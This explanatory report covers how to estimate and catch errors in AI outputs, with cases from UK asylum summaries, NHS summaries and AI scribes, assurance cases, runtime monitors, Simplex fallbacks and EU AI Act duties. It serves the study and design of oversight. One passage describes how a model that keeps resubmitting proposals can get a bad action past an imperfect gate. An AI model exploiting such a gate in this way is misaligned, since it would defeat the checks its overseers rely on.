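Both people and LLM judges miss errors and raise false alarms. A checker's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right outputs that it passes. If p is the true error rate, the share of all outputs that it flags is

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

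Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 17% of outputs. The true error rate is then 0.07/0.70, or 10%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge's results would be:

| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags (47%) are real errors. A manager who reported the flag rate as the error rate would overstate the number of errors by 70%.

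The correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates were measured. Suppose the 90% specificity came from a test in which the judge flagged 10 of 100 outputs known to be right. The judge's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The same flag rate implies that 15% of outputs are wrong if the false-alarm rate is 6%, and that none are if it is 17%.

Sensitivity can also be lower in live use than in a test. Confident wording can mislead LLM judges, so testing a judge mostly on clumsy errors would overstate its sensitivity.

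A clerk can replace some of these assumptions with direct counts. She reviews all 170 flagged outputs and a random 100 of the 830 that passed. If she judges them correctly, she should find 80 errors in the first group and two or three in the second, which suggests about 20 missed errors among the 830. Reviewing only the flagged outputs would give no estimate of the missed errors.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

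The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has an Asylum Case Summarisation tool that uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The interview transcripts can be 50 pages or longer. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool is an aid that cannot replace any part of the decision.

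The Home Office ran a pilot in two phases between May and October 2024. Officials logged 334 cases in the group with the tool and 95 in a comparison group without it. Technical specialists checked each summary before anyone used it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases continued in the ordinary way.

With the remaining summaries, officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Reviewers then assessed a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar share in each. None of the problems they recorded related to the tool.

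This result covers only summaries that had already passed a specialist's check, so it cannot show how officials would perform with the other 9%. The Home Office does not say how many decisions were in the quality sample. The pilot also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but this figure seems to come from a survey with 26 responses, so it would be six people. The evaluation recommended a full study after deployment.

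All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. In October the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. The group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, based the report on ministers' answers, letters and freedom of information responses. According to the report, the tool uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer model might make fewer errors.

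The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the numbers behind that share. Experts checked 203 summaries and failed 22% of them at a first assessment. At a second stage, they examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports 139 passes and 45 failures at the first stage, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for.

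### The government's case

When an MP asked how the Home Office would prevent inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers, the minister, Norris (2026), replied in *Asylum* that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a claim before deciding it. Regular quality checks on interviews and decisions assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted. The Home Office was also setting up a way for staff to report problems with the summaries. In another answer, Norris said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the pilot study's methods.

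This design is reasonable in principle. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript would see text that conflicts with a false summary. The summary then mainly helps her navigate a long document.

However, Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes had been spent reading the transcript, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read its summary instead of the record. This goes slightly too far, since officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and someone who knows the outline of a case can read faster without skipping anything. Still, a reader who spends a third less time on a transcript may notice less in it.

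Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the tool's output against the source. This can be true even if caseworkers must read every document, because they can do so without comparing the summary with the transcript. During the pilot, a caseworker who wanted to compare them would also have had to search for each passage, because the summaries did not include references to the transcript.

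### What 203 checks can and cannot show

The precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of items in it and hardly at all on their share of the total, so a 0.3% sample can still be informative. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the first-stage failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, and the rate confirmed at the second stage is probably between 11% and 20%. Either range is high enough to show that faulty summaries are common.

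The 0.3% is also an estimate. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the calculation uses its usual caseload of about 70,000 in four months. Counting only cases since the tool became operational on 27 April would bring the share closer to 0.4%, and it would be higher still if some cases had no summary.

In the pilot, specialists removed every summary they found faulty before a caseworker could read it. Checking three or four summaries in every thousand can show how often the tool fails, but it is a weaker safeguard because it cannot filter out the failures.

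The failure rates from the pilot and from live use probably measure different things, although Open Rights Group may be right to conclude that the tool does worse in live use. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Since then, as Illingworth found from a Home Office disclosure, experts have scored summaries on five criteria, only two of which can cause a failure. These are whether the summary is useful for getting an overview of the case and whether it is factually consistent. A separate score covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low mark on it does not fail the summary. An expert might still fail a summary with a serious omission by scoring it as unhelpful. If experts don't do this, the live rate leaves out a kind of error that the pilot counted.

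The second stage has a similar gap. It covers only summaries that failed or that an expert flagged, so it can clear a good summary that was wrongly failed but cannot find an error in one that passed without a flag. If the first experts caught 80% of faulty summaries, for example, the 30 confirmed failures would imply about 37 faulty ones among the 203, or 18%.

Even a perfect check of 203 summaries would reveal little about rare errors. Suppose one summary in 500 reverses a crucial fact, such as whether the police in the claimant's country refused to help her. A sample of 203 would have a 67% chance of containing none of these errors, although 70,000 summaries would contain about 140.

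Reports from users are no substitute for expert checks. Illingworth notes that caseworkers sent seven reports in four months to the inbox for bad summaries. If every case had a summary, that is one report per 10,000 summaries, whereas the experts' checks confirmed a failure in about one in seven. Nearly all faulty summaries must therefore have gone unreported, either because nobody noticed the fault or because nobody thought it worth reporting.

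### From a bad summary to a wrong decision

A faulty summary leads to a wrong decision only if the error is relevant to the claim and the caseworker does not correct it using the transcript.

Suppose 150 of every 1,000 summaries are faulty, and one in five of those, or 30, has an error that could change the decision. If caseworkers rely on the summary alone, all 30 lead to wrong decisions, but if they read the transcript and catch two thirds of the errors, 10 do. The Home Office's figures provide some basis for the 150, but nothing published supports the one in five or the two thirds. An estimate would require experts to decide a random sample of claims from the full record, without the summary, and to compare their decisions with the caseworkers'.

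Such a study would also need to include cases without the tool, because officials made many poor decisions before it was introduced. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined decisions up to October 2025 and found that no main decision-making unit was meeting the target for 75% of decisions to reach one of the top two quality grades. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions reached those grades, while the Home Office calculated 62% for the same year, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. In an internal check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 had too little evidence behind them and were therefore likely to be incorrect.

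These findings weaken the objection that a model is making a reliable process worse, but they also weaken the government's answer, which relies on caseworkers and quality checks. Over 80% of officials who answered the inspectors' survey felt they had too little time for interviews, and staff left at an annual rate of 42% in the year to May 2025. Senior caseworkers are supposed to assess the specialists who check decisions, but some units did not do this. In the units that did, only 38% of the assessments on decisions were satisfactory.

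### A patient invited to diabetes screening

An error in a summary led to a real mistake in the case of a London patient, as Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports. He was a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The events probably ran as follows:

1. His GP practice processed a medical document with Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that suggests a summary for a person to review.
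2. The summary did not mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and probable heart disease, and stated that he had type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".
3. A member of staff who summarises medical records noticed the mistake and began to correct it.
4. Something distracted this person, who then saved the original version instead of the corrected one.
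5. The patient received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes.
6. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found the summary in his records.

A doctor speaking for the NHS called this a "one-off case of human error". He said that the tool only makes suggestions and that a person must review every document before the practice files it. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

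The NHS account is correct about the immediate cause. The reviewer detected the error, so the review worked as a test of the summary, and the record would have been accurate if the right version had been saved. But the tool introduced the error. If a tool produces enough false summaries, some will be filed even if reviewers rarely slip. With a slip in 2% of reviews, a practice that gets 10 false summaries a year would file one about every five years, while a practice that gets 500 would file 10 a year.

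The record system evidently accepted either version of the file. A rule that links the approval to the exact text approved, like the one for edited refund amounts, would not have been enough, because the reviewer did save a version. It might have helped to show the reviewer that the saved text still contained the original diagnosis. Code could also have checked the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals, and "Health Hospital" would presumably have failed.

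A nurse and a patient who knew he didn't have diabetes discovered the mistake. Nolan quotes the NHS employee, who worried that elderly or less literate patients might not realise anything was wrong.

### Errors in AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that scribes in the health service were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that patients were often the ones who noticed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several cases:

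- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told the damage was there.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

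A doctor who rereads such a note can easily miss the error because each sentence is plausible by itself. To catch it, she would have to compare the note with the test result.

These cases show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Patients report only the mistakes they notice, and the number of correct notes is unknown. Errors are also probably more common in some appointments than in others. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) cites the researcher Charlotte Blease, who says errors are more likely when several people take part, when the patient has a complex medical history, or when the patient speaks little English. A random sample of ordinary appointments would include few of these, so a hospital should sample them separately, as with the shop's clearance cases.

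Test consultations avoid the problem of unreported errors, because researchers know what was said in each one. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one scripted scenario, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint and then changed to a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so a check that only required a quotation for each claim might have missed this error.

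The benefits of scribes are easier to measure. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, describe an evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters that NHS England uses to make the case for scribes. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and saved two to three minutes per consultation. The two doctors accept these figures but question whether they measure what matters. Checking for errors could also use up the time saved, because a doctor could easily spend two or three minutes carefully comparing each note with her memory of the consultation.

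### Human review as a safeguard and as a formality

People do catch model errors. Specialists in the Home Office pilot removed 9% of summaries, and both the summariser in London and the nurse noticed the false diabetes diagnosis. In Wu's assistant system, people found most of the silent failures when they read the output and thought it looked odd. People can also notice kinds of error that nobody thought to write a rule for.

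Sceptics say that human review often takes place without achieving its purpose. Alsherif and Deen argue that the Home Office's tools shape what a caseworker sees by generating the text she reads before deciding, and that her signing the decision does not undo that influence. A caseworker who has read that a claimant was "briefly detained" may read the transcript with that in mind and pass over the page that describes torture, and the records would be the same as if she had noticed it.

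Both views can be right about different reviews, so an organisation needs to know how many errors its own reviewers catch. The Home Office pilot could not show this. It compared decisions made with and without summaries, but nobody deliberately left errors in the summaries to see whether officials would find them. The interviews with officials don't settle the matter either. None of the officials felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but it could have done so without their noticing.

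A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the outputs they receive, then removing those errors before they affect anyone. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60%, although with so few errors it could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a reviewer who easily spots "Health City" may still overlook a missing "null".

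The cases also suggest two ways to help reviewers catch more errors. The most useful is probably to give them easy access to the source. Some officials in the Home Office pilot said they saved little time because the summaries lacked references to the transcript. Such references would also make doubtful claims quicker to check. Reviewers also need to learn which errors they missed. Tuckett found that asylum officials often did not get this feedback, for example when someone successfully appealed against their decision.

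Reviewing fewer outputs more carefully can also catch more errors. Suppose the shop has the 1,000 outputs from the earlier table, 100 of them wrong, and about 34 hours of a clerk's time. If she spends two minutes on each output and catches 20% of the errors, she finds 20. If she instead spends 12 minutes on each of the 170 outputs that the judge flagged, and catches 90% of the 80 errors among them, she finds 72. These catch rates are invented, and the second plan doesn't cover the 20 errors that the judge passed, which the shop would still have to estimate from the random sample. But a company that requires a person to approve every output may leave reviewers too little time to check each one properly.

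The people affected by a result can also check it, because they often know facts that no reviewer does. Healthwatch recommends telling patients when a doctor uses an AI scribe and giving them the notes to check. An asylum claimant would know best whether a summary had left out the most important part of her account. But the Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses AI on their cases. According to Illingworth, claimants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary.

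## What assurance can claim before and after deployment

A clerk can estimate how many refund decisions are wrong by checking a sample, and a proof can show that the steps run in the required order. An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim in its setting. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three parts: claims about properties of the system or its environment; evidence from observations, measurements and experiments; and an argument that builds from the evidence through sub-claims to one top claim. Engineers developed the method for systems where failures must be very rare, such as flight controls, but it also suits a refund workflow.

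### An assurance case for the refund workflow

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim name the model version, tasks, tools, operating conditions and acceptable risk. The paper is about robots, but the list fits office work. The invented shop might claim the following:

*With the current model, prompt and policy, at most 2% of automatic decisions on clearance items will differ from what the policy grants, for requests in English worth up to $200.*

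The sub-claims need different kinds of evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence before release | Evidence in use |
|---|---|---|
| No payment happens without a recorded decision | Proof about the workflow's structure | Monitor on every payment |
| The amount matches the decision and its ground | Proof, or a test of every branch of the code | Recalculation for every order |
| The model decides at most 1% of clearance cases wrongly when the records are right | 300 random past cases with no error | Random sample that a clerk checks |
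| At most 1% of order records are wrong | 300 random parcels opened before dispatch, with no error | Monthly sample of parcels |
| The written policy is what the shop wants | Review by managers | Complaints and appeals |

The two 1% limits add up to the 2% in the top claim. Adding them is valid even if the two kinds of error share a cause, because the chance that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

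Each clean sample of 300 supports its limit with 95% confidence. The two 5% chances of error also add up, so the shop can have only 90% confidence in both limits together. For 95% confidence in the total, it would need 368 clean checks in each sample.

The last sub-claim has no number because its evidence is people's judgement. If the managers approved a policy that did not match what they intended, customers would get the wrong refunds even if the rest of the case were flawless.

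### Which assumption each measurement tests

After release, a measurement is most useful if it tests a specific assumption and the organization has already decided what to do if that assumption fails.

| Assumption | Measurement | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New requests resemble the test cases | Mix of products, languages and reasons | Send the new kind of request to clerks and sample it separately |
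| The model behaves as it did in testing | 50 cases with known answers, run every night | Stop automatic decisions and repeat the release test |
| The model's error rate is at most 1% | 150 random decisions a month, checked by a clerk | Send all clearance cases to clerks until someone finds the cause |
| Order records match the parcels | Parcels opened before dispatch | Correct the records and review decisions that relied on them |
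| The monitors work | A planted violation every day | Treat the monitor as absent and hold payments |

The last row is necessary because a monitor can be broken without anyone noticing, like the 67 checks in Wu's system that could only pass.

The shop also needs a threshold for each response. Suppose it acts when the clerk finds at least five errors in a month's 150 decisions. If the true error rate is 1%, this happens by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the shop has an 87% chance of noticing within a month. But if the rate has only doubled to 2%, which already breaks the sub-claim, the chance is 18%. The shop could detect smaller changes by checking more decisions or by combining the results of several months.

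Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring lesser claims as well, whose failure gives early warning. A self-driving car must not hit pedestrians, for example, but engineers can count how often it comes within a metre of one. The shop could track how often clerks overturn the model's refusals after a complaint.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes contracts that specify in advance how an agent's permissions change when certain evidence arrives. An assurance case by itself only organises evidence, so without such a contract, the clerk might report seven errors and the workflow would keep paying refunds while managers discussed them.

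### How evidence goes out of date

The 300 clean test cases are evidence about one version of the workflow and one mix of requests. At least four kinds of change can make them a poor guide:

- **Changed inputs.** After Christmas, people return gifts that someone else ordered, which the test cases may not have included.
- **A model update.** The supplier may replace the model behind the same name, and the new one may read "too small" differently.
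- **An edited prompt.** A manager adds "be generous to regular customers", and the model starts to approve refunds that the policy excludes.
- **A new tool.** The model gets access to customers' past refunds and begins to treat frequent returners more strictly.

Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, likewise warn that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. They describe how Anthropic updated a research agent with long-running tasks. An update could reach agents halfway through a task, so the team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved users over gradually. The shop could do the same and have a clerk check the new version's first few hundred decisions before it handled the rest.

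Evidence can also become outdated between a check and the action that relies on it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent redesigning a cooling plate for a battery. The agent tests its new design against the current official version, but another task changes the official version before the agent submits its design. The test result is still true of the design it covered, but it no longer justifies updating the official version.

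Researchers have paid little attention to whether results stay valid over time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Only 14 were mainly about this question, compared with 105 about behaviour.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger that matches each piece of evidence to a deployment, a set of tests and a distribution of cases, and never transfers evidence from one deployment to another. This prevents unjustified claims, but it could be expensive for a company that edits its prompts every week.

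Repeating a test takes less work than creating one, since the right answers to the 300 cases are already on file. But if a developer keeps editing the prompt until all 300 pass, the prompt may fit those cases and fail on others. The clean result then no longer supports the 1% limit, and the shop needs new cases.

Test results can also support weaker claims than they appear to. Wang and colleagues found no hazardous change in 29 trials of their prototype, but they warn that this shows conformance on a fixed set of cases, not the probability that the system is safe. Even if the 29 trials had been a random sample, they could have ruled out only hazard rates above about 10%.

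### A framework for continuous assurance

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-phase framework for keeping an assurance case up to date. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility.

Before deployment, engineers verify a model of the robot with two formal tools. One checks the robot's behaviour, such as whether it visits points in the right order, and the other calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. The results support goals in a diagram of the assurance case. Each goal can have machine-readable labels, including a condition to monitor, a minimum confidence score such as 0.95, and the estimated cost of producing new evidence.

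The framework uses two kinds of monitor during operation. An assumption monitor detects violations of engineers' assumptions about the sensors or controls. If it finds one, the framework marks the affected goal as reopened and attaches the log. A confidence monitor tracks a goal's score and reopens the goal if the score falls below the minimum.

The third phase begins when someone changes the system or when alerts persist:

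1. Engineers collect the changes, logs, incident reports and reopened goals.
2. An impact analysis classifies each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain.
3. Engineers rank the invalid and uncertain goals by safety and by the cost of new evidence, and choose proof, simulation or manual review for each.
4. New evidence closes the goal, its version number increases, and engineers restore or adjust the monitor's limits.

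If the invented shop replaced its model, the goal about the order of payments would stay valid but the goal about eligibility would not. The shop would therefore repeat the test on clearance cases but not the proof. This takes less work than starting again and is safer than assuming nothing has changed.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the first phase, so the runtime and change phases are proposals without test results. Their software updates the diagram when results from the probability tool change, but engineers still link the other tool's results by hand.

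The framework may also be harder to apply to office work. The robot's radiation sensor detects when the dose is too high, while a wrong refund produces no comparable signal. The eligibility confidence score could stay at 0.95 indefinitely unless a clerk checked decisions and entered the results.

### Simplex designs and safe fallbacks

Some systems can respond to a failed check by giving control to a more trusted component. This is the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts:

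- a primary controller, which performs well but which engineers cannot fully verify
- a backup controller, which continuously computes a safe response
- a monitor, which watches for an imminent breach of the safety limits
- decision logic, which chooses the controller whose output reaches the machine

The switch must happen while the backup can still prevent harm. The nuclear robot's safety controller works similarly. It slows the robot if radiation exceeds one level. If radiation exceeds a higher level, it stops the robot until people retrieve it.

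Runtime assurance is attractive for workflows with a model step because the safety argument concerns the gate and the fallback instead of the model, so a company could replace the model without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is true. The model must have no way around the gate, engineers must have certified the fallback, and the gate must remain reliable however many proposals the model makes.

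A common kind of gate lets the model submit proposals until one is accepted, and so fails the last condition. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals and its errors are independent. If the model submits up to ten bad proposals, the chance of a bad action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With up to 50 proposals it is 92%. Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate determine the full set of acceptable actions first, so that further attempts give the model no new chance of getting a bad action accepted.

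They also prove a limit on what any gate can do when its information is incomplete. Suppose two customers send identical emails and photos about a sticking zip, but only one zip is faulty. A gate that approves the honest claim 90% of the time must also approve the other 90% of the time, because it cannot distinguish them. In general, if α is the risk of a wrong approval, β the chance of holding back a right one, and δ a measure of how different the evidence looks in the two cases, then

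α + β + δ ≥ 1

Better evidence, such as inspecting the jacket, increases δ and so allows both error rates to fall.

Many office workflows also have no obvious safe fallback. Paying every doubtful claim gives money to people who are not owed it, refusing them all withholds money from people who are, and waiting harms a customer who needs the refund. In an asylum case, a wrong grant, a wrong refusal and a long delay can all be serious. A clerk may decide better than the model, but nobody has verified the clerk either, and there may be too few clerks. If the shop gets 10,000 requests a month and its clerks can handle 500, sending them everything would leave a backlog of 9,500 after one month.

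Companies can sometimes create a fallback by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous bus its own track, so that simpler and more reliable safety checks are enough. Similarly, the shop could let the workflow approve refunds but leave every refusal to a clerk. Whenever the model or a monitor fails, the shop could pay claims under $20 automatically. It would lose some money, but only a little on each claim, and customers with small claims would not have to wait.

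*ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise on industrial operations, also separates the model's proposal from an independent check. The paper states that this separation alone doesn't provide the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

### Three positions on model steps

One position is to keep as much of the workflow as possible in ordinary code and prove that code correct. The best argument for this is that a proof covers untested cases and stays valid when the supplier changes the model. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs close to this, in which conventional software guards the AI components so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible.

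Taking the judgement away from the model is difficult because it then has to be written into rules. In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems that captured specialist knowledge in explicit rules. Bloomfield and Rushby note that individually reasonable rules could be inconsistent or incomplete together, which was one reason the systems fell out of favour. The rules in a fully coded refund policy might also prove inconsistent or incomplete when applied to the sticking zip.

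People who hold a second position accept the model step and rely on monitoring. They can point out that designers cannot foresee every email, but a monitor only has to handle the emails customers send. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, and cite a study in which it reduced household agents' unsafe actions by 65%. But monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

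Monitoring also has a timing problem, since it often finds an error only after the harm is done. This may be acceptable for a mistaken $65 refund, which the shop can absorb, but a monthly sample is a poor safeguard against sending a patient's records to the wrong clinic.

Sceptics hold a third position, that monitoring only moves the problem. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that every step can pass its check while the sequence as a whole goes wrong, and that more validation "only shifts where it appears". Monitors also need their own specifications and validation. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that adding a fire suppression system creates a new hazard, since the system might fail. The false alarms in Elina's tests of Maat support this objection.

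But moving a problem can make it much easier. For example, comparing the size ordered with the size sent is far simpler than deciding eligibility from an email.

The commentary also seems to count steps as valid too readily. In its example, a system retrieves incomplete information and interprets it misleadingly. Both steps would fail under a contract that required complete information and a correct interpretation. But no existing program can fully check an interpretation, so the sceptics are right about the hardest steps.

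The best choice therefore depends on the step. Ordinary code and proof suit calculating the amount, and monitoring suits deciding eligibility if the shop can tolerate some errors. If errors are serious and hard to detect, it may be better to leave the decision to people.

### Whether assurance shifts to runtime

When a workflow includes a model, some assurance work moves from design to runtime, but not all of it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the usual proof that a backup controller is safe. In the paper's case study, neural networks prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. However, Mehmood and colleagues first had to prove that the architecture itself was safe.

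Wan and colleagues' bound shows why runtime evidence cannot replace this earlier work. The chance of any violation during a series of decisions is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α₁ to α_T limit the gate's risk of error at each decision and η is the risk that the argument made at design time is wrong. With 100 decisions, a limit of 0.01% for each and an η of 0.5%, the total is 1.5%. If η is 5%, even a perfect gate cannot bring the guarantee below 5%.

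Knowing a system's design also makes its operating record stronger evidence of future reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is about 50%. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that it has no faults, the same record supports a prediction of about 10n further hours. A programmer can reach that confidence about the few lines of code that compute a refund, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in the model that decides eligibility. Each month without failure is therefore weaker evidence that the eligibility step will remain reliable.

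Runtime evidence therefore supplements design-time evidence, although the assurance argument relies on it more for a model step. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats monitoring and verified safety limits as complements to testing and proof. A monitor can even add work before release, because someone has to specify and test it too.

### What the rules require

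The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A system that shortlists job applicants would generally qualify, but the shop's refund workflow probably would not.

| Provision | What it requires | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | Process |
| Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions for use | Outcome |
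| Article 72 | Collection and analysis of performance data after release, to evaluate continuing compliance | Both |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out the logging duty. The article's second paragraph, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. A full record of the jacket run would satisfy such a duty even though the refund was wrong.

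The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closest to requiring correct results, and it applies throughout the system's lifecycle. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and a declared accuracy figure is informative only if the metric measures whether results are correct. The share of correctly formatted outputs, for example, would not measure this.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to document a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must use the data to evaluate whether the system complies with requirements that include logging and accuracy. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

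*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements in Articles 12 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The postponement does not mention Article 72, which is in another chapter, but there will be little compliance to monitor until the underlying requirements apply.

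Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

NIST's current publication on monitoring, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), imposes no duties. It proposes categories of monitoring and lists unsolved problems, based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. It also quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods, so companies cannot yet use it as a set of instructions.

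RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists the six categories as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts, so they cover both process and outcome. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, one of the difficulties NIST identified is getting reliable ground-truth data. The refund workflow has the same difficulty with its eligibility decisions.
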